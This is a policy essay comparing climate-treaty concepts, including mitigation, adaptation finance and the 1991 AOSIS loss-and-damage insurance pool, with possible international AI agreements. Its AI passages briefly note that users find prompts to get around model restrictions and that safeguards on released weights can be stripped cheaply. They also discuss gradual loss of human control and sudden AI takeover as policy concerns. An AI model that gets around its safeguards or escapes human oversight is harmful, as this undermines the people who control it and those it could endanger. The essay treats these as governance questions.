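# Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage in the climate regime as a precedent for international AI agreements

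## The climate treaties, the country groups and the AI regime they are compared with

International climate negotiations distinguish between mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions so that less climate change occurs. For example, when other countries burn less coal and oil, the sea around a low-lying island rises less than it would have. Adaptation means changing how people live, build or farm so that a given amount of climate change does less harm, as when the islanders build a seawall because the sea is still rising somewhat. Loss and damage is the harm that mitigation and adaptation have not prevented, such as the loss of the islanders' fields and village graves if the water gets past the wall.

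The island is invented but realistic. Roberts, Zakieldeen and Niyitegeka (2023), in *Pocket Guide on Loss and Damage under the UNFCCC*, report that the people of the Carteret Islands in Papua New Guinea have lost half their land since 1994, and that some families have moved to Bougainville, about 80 kilometres away. The figure does not separate out how much of the loss was due to warming. Unlike fields, graves mostly have no price, and negotiators call the loss of things like life, territory, cultural heritage and sense of place "non-economic".

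Loss and damage is the least settled of these concepts. The climate treaties contain no agreed definition of it, and the one given above is only the most common. Roberts and colleagues also distinguish harm that more mitigation or adaptation would have avoided from harm that nothing could have avoided. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If a higher wall would have saved the graves but the island could not afford one, the loss is also a failure of adaptation, or of whoever might have paid for it.

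"Mitigation" also has a narrower meaning in climate policy than in writing about AI, where it can refer to any safeguard that lowers a risk. In climate policy it chiefly means cutting emissions, but it also covers protecting and expanding the forests and other "sinks" that take greenhouse gases out of the air. The 1992 climate convention itself departs from this usage when it refers to measures to "mitigate" the adverse effects of climate change, which negotiators would now call adaptation (United Nations, 1992).

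Developing countries have argued since 1991 that the climate treaties should cover adaptation and loss and damage as well as emissions. Small island states asked that year for money for loss and damage, and in 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for it. This dispute is a possible precedent for international agreements on AI.

### The treaties

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in May 1992 and in force since March 1994, is the parent treaty. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. By its stated aim it is a mitigation treaty, although it also obliges the richer members to help particularly vulnerable developing countries with the costs of adaptation. It set no binding national limits on emissions. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a page by the treaty's secretariat,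 notes that industrialised countries only had to adopt policies and report on them periodically.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 added binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised and former communist countries and the European Union. These targets averaged a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no binding targets. A second round of targets ran from 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that contained them did not receive enough acceptances until October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

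The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of December 2015 sets a shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying for 1.5°C. Every party, rich or poor, must submit a plan for contributing to this goal every five years, but each government decides what its plan promises. A country must take domestic measures towards its plan and go further with each new one, but it has no duty to meet the target it chose. Adaptation has its own article, as does loss and damage, but the wording on loss and damage is soft. The parties "recognize the importance" of addressing it and "should" enhance support.

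### Who owes what, and who negotiates

All of these treaties rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all states must act on climate change but do not all owe the same. The 1992 text contains two grounds for the difference. The first is how much a country has contributed to the problem, and the preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and then-current emissions. The second is how much a country can do, which the principle's full name calls "respective capabilities". The drafters concluded that developed countries should take the lead.

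The principle does not specify how much countries' obligations should differ. At Kyoto, negotiators set targets for one group of countries and none for the other. In Paris, they added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" and required a plan from every country. China now emits more than any other country, while the United States remains the largest historical emitter, according to Volcovici's (2026) Reuters report, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

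The UNFCCC lists its developed-country parties in Annex I, which covers the countries that belonged in 1992 to the OECD, the organisation of industrialised economies, plus Russia and other states then leaving communism. Annex II leaves out the former communist states, and its members must provide money for both cutting emissions and adaptation in developing countries. According to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, the parties outside Annex I are mostly developing countries. Because the Annex I list dates from 1992, a country that has grown rich since then is not added automatically.

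Developing countries negotiate mainly through the G77, a group that dates from 1964, works across the whole UN and acts with China in the climate talks. The UNFCCC (2025) lists 136 parties as members, including the United Arab Emirates, which exports oil, and Vanuatu, which is threatened by rising seas. Because their interests differ so widely, members also speak through smaller groups, as UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* explains. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has 39 members, formed in 1990 at a climate conference in Geneva and made the first loss-and-damage proposal in 1991. Gabbatiss (2022), in *The struggle over 'loss and damage' in UN climate talks*, calls it the driving force on the subject ever since. The least developed countries are forty-odd states that the UN classifies by measures including income, health and education, and many of them are not small islands. The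 groups overlap. Haiti, for example, belongs to AOSIS, the least developed countries and the G77.

Among developed countries, the European Union negotiates as a bloc, and the looser Umbrella Group includes the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2023, the United Kingdom.

The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal treaty notice, dates the United States' exit from the Paris Agreement to 27 January 2026. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) sets its exit from the parent treaty, the UNFCCC, for 27 February 2027. No other country has ever announced that it would leave the UNFCCC, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The United States, the largest historical emitter, is still a party to the UNFCCC for now, but it sent no official delegation to the 2026 conference.

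### Decisions by consensus

The members of the UNFCCC meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, and decide by consensus. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this unplanned practice to the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, where governments failed to adopt rules of procedure. Draft rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, which is ordinary UN practice. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests, wanted no votes on matters of substance. Among the other governments, donors, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions, while developing countries, who outnumber the donors, wanted to vote on them.

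The UNFCCC secretariat recorded in 1996 that the COP was applying all the draft rules except rule 42, on voting, and thirty years later it is still doing so. The parties could instead change the voting rule by amending the treaties, which takes a three-quarters vote, but each government would then have to ratify the amendment, and the new rule could end up applying to only some states.

The parties also have not agreed on what consensus means. It is usually taken to mean that no party states an objection. In Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries stopped the COP from adopting that year's accord. In Cancún a year later, the conference president overruled Bolivia, the only country objecting, and declared that "consensus does not mean unanimity". Depledge finds no consistent distinction in the record between objections that block a decision and objections that a chair can ignore.

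The most recent text to fail for lack of consensus was the "Antalya pact", the main political text of COP31 in Turkey in November 2026. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Murat Kurum, telling delegates, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text." Accounts differ on who was to blame. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) says the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries objected to the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames the EU and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. An agenda item on how the COP makes decisions also ended without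 consensus and was carried over to the next session.

Developing countries cannot outvote the countries that would have to pay. The paying countries have let through every COP decision about money, including gains for developing countries such as the loss and damage fund agreed in 2022, on terms they could accept.

### The AI side of the comparison

In the study of international relations, a regime is the set of rules, bodies and regular meetings through which states handle a shared problem. The climate regime is centred on treaties, while the AI regime consists mostly of meetings, reports and promises.

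"An AI regime centred on frontier catastrophe" means arrangements that focus on mass harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The harms are AI-assisted bioweapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The materials for such a regime include a series of summits, held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence first published in full in January 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two bodies the UN has added: a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. Two sets of voluntary commitments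 followed in autumn 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?*, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which The Next Web (2026) covered in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

The shorthand slightly misdescribes some of these, since both scientific reports also cover harms well short of catastrophe. It describes what a regime might mainly address.

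There is no binding global treaty on frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. AI governance is at a stage comparable to the climate negotiations before 1992, when states were still arguing about what a first treaty should contain and AOSIS made its proposal.

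### What a precedent has to show

Does the dispute over the climate treaties show that an AI regime should also provide for adaptation and repair? Adaptation would mean changes that reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability. Repair would mean money or other help after harm, whether or not anyone admits fault.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that the comparison is used in several ways. Copying a policy, for instance by building an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires the two fields to be closely alike. Borrowing concepts or taking a warning from a failure requires much less similarity. A difference between the fields can also be instructive if it explains why a policy that worked in one would not work in the other. By that standard,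 the climate vocabulary could be useful for AI even if a loss-and-damage fund turned out to be an unsuitable model.

The stronger claim, that what happened with climate is a reason to expect or demand the same for AI, holds only if the two cases share the features that produced the climate outcome. Both problems cross borders, and in both a few countries do most of the producing. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States and China hold roughly 75 and 15 per cent, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But these similarities matter only if they helped developing countries win in the climate negotiations. Those countries may have won because some 130 states held together in a forum where nothing passes over their objection, in which case it matters whether AI has a comparable bloc and forum. Or they may have won mainly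 because anyone can add up a country's past emissions, in which case it matters whether anyone can do the same for harm from AI.

Historical evidence cannot establish which it was. Hatz collects the standard cautions from the nuclear literature, which are that there is only one case and that it cannot be rerun with a feature removed. Careful research can at most trace the negotiations closely enough to show which arguments and pressures moved governments, and when.

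A good causal explanation of the climate talks would support a forecast that countries left out of an AI agreement will press for adaptation and repair, and may eventually get some of what they ask for. Concluding that the agreement's drafters should include these from the start requires a further premise, such as that the claims are just, or that conceding them early is less burdensome than fighting over them for thirty years. Either premise would need its own defence.

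## Adaptation in the climate regime and its counterpart for AI

### Why adaptation came second

Many of the governments that negotiated the 1992 convention expected climate agreements to follow the recent success of the ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987, which had dealt with another global pollutant by setting up a general framework and then adding cuts. Economics also supported a treaty focused on cutting emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air in Poland helps Fiji as much as it helps Poland, so every country has a reason to leave the cutting to others, and a treaty can counter that incentive. Because the benefits of adaptation are more local, as when a seawall protects one stretch of Fiji, many officials saw it as a domestic matter for national budgets or ordinary aid. The convention's stated objective mentions adaptation only by ecosystems, which should have enough time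 to adapt "naturally".

The early funding rules followed the same reasoning. The Global Environment Facility, which handled the convention's money at first, paid for projects with global benefits, while most adaptation projects have local benefits. In 1995 the first COP decided that support for adaptation would come in stages, starting with studies and planning, so for some years a developing country could get a grant to map its vulnerable coasts but not to protect them.

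Many environmentalists thought even talking about adaptation was dangerous. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in *Earth in the Balance* (1992) that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness". He and others feared that governments expecting to cope with a warmer world would do less to prevent one. Oil exporters added to the suspicion. Saudi Arabia insisted on negotiating help for adaptation together with help for countries that would lose oil income as others cut emissions. This slowed progress on both.

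Perhaps the best-known attack on this attitude is *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 commentary in *Nature* by Roger Pielke Jr. and three co-authors. It argued that emissions cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate, while floods and storms were already hurting people. It added that the damage was growing largely for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of towns on exposed coasts. In the Philippines, for example, officials had begun to worry about the sea rising by a few millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres or more. The commentary argued that treating adaptation as merely a consequence of failed mitigation left poor people exposed to the dangers that climate policy was supposed to prevent.

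The Philippine example complicates developing countries' claims as well as Gore's. A seawall there would mostly compensate for groundwater pumping, so a government that asks rich emitters to pay for it has to say how much of the cost they are responsible for. In 2007, both sides argued mainly from intuition about whether adaptation undermines mitigation. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

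### From the 2001 funds to the tripling goal

Developing countries won their first dedicated money at the 2001 COP in Marrakech, where governments agreed on three funds. The Least Developed Countries Fund would help the poorest states draw up and carry out urgent adaptation plans, and the Special Climate Change Fund would cover adaptation among other things. Both depended on donations, while the Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, had its own income.

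The Adaptation Fund raised money from carbon credits. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a company or government in a rich country could pay for a project in a poor one, such as a wind farm, and receive credits for the emissions it avoided. The fund took 2 per cent of the credits from most projects and sold them. Developing countries hold a majority on its board. Their national institutions can apply for money directly instead of going through a UN agency or a development bank, which was unusual at the time.

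The levy meant the fund didn't have to ask donors for money every year, but it also tied the fund's income to the carbon market. When the price of credits collapsed in the early 2010s, the fund came to rely mostly on donations. Governments have since agreed on a 5 per cent levy for the Paris Agreement's own carbon market.

At the 2010 COP in Cancún, governments declared that adaptation must have "the same priority" as mitigation. Article 7 of the Paris Agreement then set a global goal on adaptation, which African governments had sought. The goal is to increase countries' capacity to adapt, strengthen their resilience and reduce their vulnerability. Under Article 9, climate finance should aim for a balance between adaptation and mitigation.

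The Paris Agreement's mitigation goal is a temperature, which anyone can check. The adaptation goal has no such number, partly because no common unit measures how safe a country is from floods, crop failure and heat. Negotiators spent the decade after the agreement trying to define progress on adaptation, and agreed on eleven targets in Dubai in 2023 and 59 indicators in Belém, Brazil, in 2025.

Countries had more success agreeing on numerical targets for finance. In Glasgow in 2021, the COP urged developed countries to at least double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, which would bring it to about $40 billion a year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) reports that, at the start of the Belém conference, the least developed countries proposed tripling adaptation finance from 2025 levels and AOSIS asked for a new finance goal. The 194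 countries present eventually called for a tripling by 2035, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *COP30 Delivers Hard-Won Consensus on Adaptation Finance* reports. They did not specify the baseline year.

### Need, money and COP31

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the costs of adaptation with what donors provide. Its November 2026 report, summarised in Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026), estimates that developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035. International public finance for adaptation in those countries was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of that amount and only a billion dollars more than the year before. Including what private businesses will have to spend to protect themselves could double the estimate of need.

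Tripling would bring the total to between $85 billion and $120 billion a year, which UNEP expects to cover only 20 to 29 per cent of needs after accounting for inflation. The range of roughly $35 billion comes from the missing baseline. Tripling the lower estimate for 2024 gives about $85 billion, while tripling the Glasgow target gives $120 billion.

We don't yet know whether donors met the Glasgow target, because complete figures for 2025 do not exist. To meet it, they would have had to add at least $8 billion in one year. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* reports that in 2025 UNEP thought developed countries would miss the target if trends continued. A year later, UNEP considered the target still within reach, because the multilateral development banks had probably increased their lending and grants significantly. Money from one developing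 country to another has also grown, from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

African governments wanted COP31 to settle the baseline for tripling adaptation finance. allAfrica's *Africa's Push to Triple Adaptation Finance Left Off Official COP31 Agenda* (2026) quotes Antwi-Boasiako Amoah, who chairs the African negotiating group: "Where are we starting from? Are we starting from the doubling?" The article reports that African governments had pressed for a separate agenda item on tripling since the June talks in Bonn, and that the European Union signalled before the summit that it would not accept one. Countries did not reach consensus on the request at the opening session, and the conference president ruled that they could discuss the matter under existing items.

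One of those existing items was the global goal on adaptation. In *Parties clash over adaptation finance*, written for the Third World Network, Hong (2026) reports that the G77 and China asked there for a baseline, a path towards the target and a way of tracking it, while developed countries proposed an option with no text on adaptation finance. *Week One Recap*, a blog post by the Kenyan campaign and research group Power Shift Africa, says the EU, the UK and Norway argued that the baseline and delivery of the tripling belonged only in a separate work programme on climate finance.

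The work programme did not settle it either. Carbon Brief's *NEW: Slimmed-down climate finance text lands* (2026) reports that its draft text shrank from 11 pages to two on 19 November. The longer version had 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and the shorter one had a single set around the entire text. Under the shorter draft, UNFCCC's *Work programme on climate finance* (2026), countries would hold workshops, send in their views and receive annual reports during 2027 and 2028, in a "non-punitive and non-prescriptive" manner.

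The Antalya pact was the conference's last chance to adopt the $120 billion figure, but the draft kept the pledge to triple adaptation finance without the figure, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*. A version from the final night, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), repeated UNEP's $305 billion estimate and noted the gap between needs and money "with concern". The pact was not adopted, and the conference closed without a decision on the $120 billion target.

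Governments adopted separate decisions on the global goal, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund. Chatterjee and Kung call the outcomes weak and blame resistance from developed countries. Under a late draft on the global goal, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), countries would test the 59 indicators voluntarily and a task force of experts would write voluntary guidance on measuring them.

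The Adaptation Fund received $50.2 million in new pledges, about a sixth of its target of at least $300 million a year. Spain pledged more than half of this, $27.8 million, and Germany pledged $11.1 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, although Australia was presiding over the negotiations.

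Formal parity with mitigation has brought adaptation some gains. Adaptation now has its own treaty article, funds and indicators, and yearly adaptation finance has grown from about $20 billion in 2019, the figure implied by the Glasgow target, to around $30 billion. No one can say how much of the increase the pledges caused, and adaptation finance from developed countries dipped in 2023 even though their total climate finance rose. Funding also remains unequal. *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) puts the total that developed countries mobilised for developing countries in 2024 at a record $136.7 billion. UNEP's figure of around $30 billion for adaptation is between a fifth and a quarter of that, although the two totals are counted slightly differently.

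Developing countries have mainly gained a standard by which to judge donors. Their ministers can now cite a pledge and a UN estimate to show how far rich countries have fallen short. But no government owes any particular sum, and those that pay can decline to discuss the amount. An AI agreement that recognises adaptation as a goal but leaves the funding for later would probably have a similar result.

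### Adapting society to advanced AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. It compares adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, and takes as given both the AI capability and how far it has spread. The counterpart of climate mitigation is capability modification, the paper's term for changing what AI systems can do or who can use them. A company does this when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or keeps the model on its own servers so that it can block some users.

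They think that policy for the most advanced AI relies too heavily on capability modification, which will become less effective as developers multiply. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

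As costs fall, a rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will apply to more and more developers, and some day perhaps to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider policing all of them impractical and undesirable. Regulators could instead concentrate on the most capable models at any given time. That may remain feasible, but older models with dangerous abilities would then spread beyond their control. In climate policy, by contrast, cheaper solar panels and batteries make mitigation easier.

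Safeguards on the models also have gaps. Some developers release models without them. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Users of closed models find prompts that get around the restrictions, and weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

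Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Capability modification acts on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the last three through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write "spear phishing" emails, fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell the stolen information to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company could keep its employees' names and contact details private, and governments could make prosecution more likely. Fines and prison sentences come after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues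 count them as avoidance because they mainly serve to deter future criminals.

Defence is for when the emails arrive anyway. The company can train its employees to recognise them, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, the company needs a remedy. It can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the buyer cannot be sure which of the documents are real. Governments can also make working for the foreign state less attractive to the company's engineers, whose know-how the state may need to use the documents.

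The same scheme applies to an attack on a power grid. Avoidance includes better detection of intruders and international agreements on prosecuting them, and defence includes AI tools that find and patch weaknesses. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, practice in restarting the grid and compensation for those who suffered losses.

Compensation falls under adaptation in this scheme, whereas the climate talks treat payment after harm as a separate subject. An AI agreement with a chapter on "adaptation" could therefore include compensation or leave it out, depending on which definition the drafters used.

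The boundary between adaptation and capability modification is not always clear either. One of the paper's other examples is a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer oversee them. Bernardi and colleagues list heavy spending on making AI systems act as people wish among the defences, but this seems to change the systems themselves. Their other suggestions, such as requiring human approval for certain decisions and protecting whistleblowers, fit the definition of adaptation better.

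Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They expect this to be harder for AI than for climate change or smoking, because AI changes quickly and often contributes to harm indirectly. Even with smoking, governments took decades to act on well-understood evidence. The paper is meant to generate options, and they say explicitly that they do not judge the merits of the measures they list. It includes no cost estimate to compare with UNEP's $305 billion.

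### Adaptation buffers

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading company first builds a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. During the buffer, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare.

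Toner's opponents would respond to the danger by stopping such models from spreading at all. She names Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models. The argument for this approach is that terrorist groups exist and that a single successful attack with an engineered virus could kill millions. Toner accepts both points, but objects that the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling.

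She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon shrank every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that enforcing the real nuclear regime took decades of diplomacy, continual spending and even military confrontation, and that enforcement was as workable as it was because bomb-makers need enriched uranium.

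Toner suggests using the buffer to help power and water companies rework their security, to get the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable, and to plan for recovery from a large attack. Against biological weapons, she lists screening of synthetic DNA orders, faster vaccine production, disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment such as masks. She presents these as sketches by a non-expert. She also supports lengthening the buffer by temporarily delaying the release of new capabilities or by forecasting them earlier, for instance through trials of how much a model helps people make a weapon. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

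Gore's complaint about laziness does not really apply to this version of adaptation, since Toner wants both some restriction and a large, urgent effort to prepare. But a government could still adopt the argument against restriction and skip the preparation. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

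She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues are more willing to apply adaptation to loss of control, but they discuss a gradual loss, which leaves time to respond. Neither work gives much reason to rely on adaptation in a sudden takeover.

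Most of Toner's measures would be useful even if no AI-enabled attack occurred. Masks and vaccine factories help against natural epidemics, and better computer security protects a hospital from ordinary criminals. This makes the spending easier to justify at home, but it also leads to the difficulty that Pielke and his co-authors found in the Philippines. A poor country that asked AI-producing states to pay for its hospital's security would have to explain how much of the hospital's weakness was due to AI and how much to fifteen-year-old software.

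The buffer also helps some countries more than others. It ends at about the same time everywhere, but a bank in London will make better use of two years' warning than a district hospital in Malawi. Climate adaptation finance is meant to narrow such gaps.

### Paying for access and paying for protection

The main UN proposal for international AI funding has a different purpose, which is to widen access to AI. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, recommended a global fund for AI in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or computing time, and researchers and small firms in poorer countries would receive computing power, data, models and training. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the advisory body, drew an explicit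 comparison with climate when she argued for the fund.

The proposed AI fund resembles the climate funds for adaptation in that those who have gained most from a technology would pay to help those who have gained least. But the adaptation funds help countries withstand harm, while the AI fund would help them obtain something useful. Its closest equivalent in climate finance is the money that helps developing countries build solar plants, which UN negotiators classify as mitigation finance.

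The proposal has moved slowly. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on governments and companies to create the fund, with a target of $3 billion in total, about a tenth of one year's adaptation finance. In 2025, France joined several foundations and companies to launch Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with $400 million in initial commitments. It also focuses mainly on access, through open data and tools.

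Individual states and AI companies provide the money for protection. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded a competition for AI systems that find and repair weaknesses in software, which Bernardi and colleagues cite as an example of preparing for a capability before it spread. In 2024 the UK announced up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. The same year, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million "societal resilience fund", mostly to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI-generated content. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get or by when. All of this funding is voluntary, and unlike the Adaptation Fund, it gives developing countries no claim on the money and no seat on a board.

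Protection against AI may spread across borders more easily than protection against the sea. When someone repairs a flaw in widely used free software, the repair is available to a clinic in Nairobi as well as one in Ohio, though the clinic still needs someone to install it and a computer recent enough to run it. The economic argument that made adaptation look like a domestic matter in 1992 is weaker for AI, because a country that pays only for its own defences may unintentionally help others.

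The same grant can sometimes pay for both access and protection. Bernardi and colleagues want AI companies to give defenders access to their best systems, and a government agency that learns to use AI well will be better at spotting its misuse. But a country that uses an access grant to put AI into its banks, schools and welfare offices will have more to lose when those systems fail or someone attacks them, and the grant may not pay for any protection.

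The reasons for funding access and protection also differ. A country can ask for access because it has been left out of something valuable, even if AI has never harmed it. Asking others to pay for its protection is closer to what island states have argued since 1991, that the countries producing a danger should help those exposed to it. Hall's comparison supports the request for access, but the request for protection needs an argument about who is responsible for the danger, which the case for an access fund does not provide.

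## Loss and damage, from the 1991 insurance pool to the 2022 fund

### Beyond adaptation, or part of it

Governments have never agreed on whether loss and damage is separate from adaptation. In the negotiations, developing countries have mostly described it as harm beyond the limits of adaptation, which no seawall or hardier crop could have prevented. Developed countries have mostly treated it as a branch of adaptation. The disagreement affects who pays, because donors can point to the adaptation funds they already support if loss and damage counts as adaptation. Treating it as separate lets developing countries ask for a new fund and for money beyond what donors have promised.

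Opinion among specialists is more varied than this. For *A typology of loss and damage perspectives* (2017), Boyd, James and colleagues interviewed 38 negotiators, researchers and practitioners in 2015 and sorted their answers into four perspectives. Some people counted every effect of human-caused climate change as potential loss and damage, and thought existing work on mitigation and adaptation was enough to prevent it. Others saw a problem of risk management, and wanted to combine adaptation, disaster planning and insurance without separating avoidable from unavoidable harm. A third group focused on the limits to adaptation, often for individual households. One interviewee described mothers who eat less after a crop failure, until the lack of food damages their health. The fourth group, whose view Boyd and colleagues call existential, talked about justice and irreversible losses, such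 as the loss of a homeland, and were the most likely to bring up resettlement or compensation.

Suppose a drought ruins a harvest and nobody can tell whether warming made it worse. People who focused on risk management or limits to adaptation would help the farmers anyway, because they were concerned with all climate-related disasters. On the other two views, loss and damage means harm from human-caused climate change, so the farmers' claim depends on what caused the drought.

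The interviewers avoided asking about money to see who would raise it. Several interviewees said that for others the subject was really about compensation, but nobody described their own position that way. People also used the same words to mean different things. One practitioner used "insurance" to mean a payout some months after a farmer pays a premium, but he said other people were asking "where am I going to move my 25000 island population to resettle".

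The harm is also hard to add up. Hossain, Huq and Khan (2021), in *The intractability of loss and damage issues in climate negotiations*, use "loss" for what is gone for good, such as a life, and "damage" for what someone can repair, such as a road. Losses are also divided into economic and non-economic. Economic losses are losses of things people buy and sell, such as buildings and crops. The cyclones that hit Mozambique in 2019 caused about $3.2 billion of loss and damage, roughly 22 per cent of the country's GDP. A flooded house can involve both kinds of loss, since its owner can price the walls but not the fact that her grandparents lived there. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, cites studies in which some affected communities did not separate the two.

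### The 1991 insurance pool

AOSIS made the first proposal to pay for loss and damage in December 1991, while governments were still drafting the UNFCCC. Robert Van Lierop, an American civil rights lawyer who served as Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, led the effort as the alliance's first chair. Gabbatiss (2023) quotes him in *The Carbon Brief Interview* as saying that "we didn't want to just have a talking session". Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer, drafted much of the proposal and borrowed from treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills.

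AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) proposed two new bodies. An International Climate Fund would pay for measures against the effects of climate change. An International Insurance Pool would pay for loss and damage from sea-level rise in the developing countries most at risk, meaning small islands and states with low-lying coasts. Only industrialised countries would pay into the pool, and their contributions would be mandatory. The pool was therefore closer to a compensation fund than to ordinary insurance, in which the people at risk pay the premiums.

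The total would be an agreed percentage of the payers' combined gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income. Each country's share of the total would be the average of its share of the group's GNP and its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions, both from the previous year. Suppose three payers have a combined GNP of $10 trillion and agree to contribute 0.1 per cent of it, or $10 billion.

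| Country | Share of GNP | Share of CO2 emissions | Average | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 55% | $5.5 billion |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20% | $2.0 billion |
| C | 20% | 30% | 25% | $2.5 billion |

Country C has a smaller economy than B but pays more because it emits three times as much. AOSIS argued that the scheme would give the payers a reason to cut emissions, but the formula alone provides only a weak one. If C halved its emissions, its bill would fall to about $1.9 billion, but A and B would make up the difference. If all three halved their emissions, nobody's bill would change. The payers had a better reason to cut emissions together, since they would owe nothing until the sea had risen fast enough or far enough.

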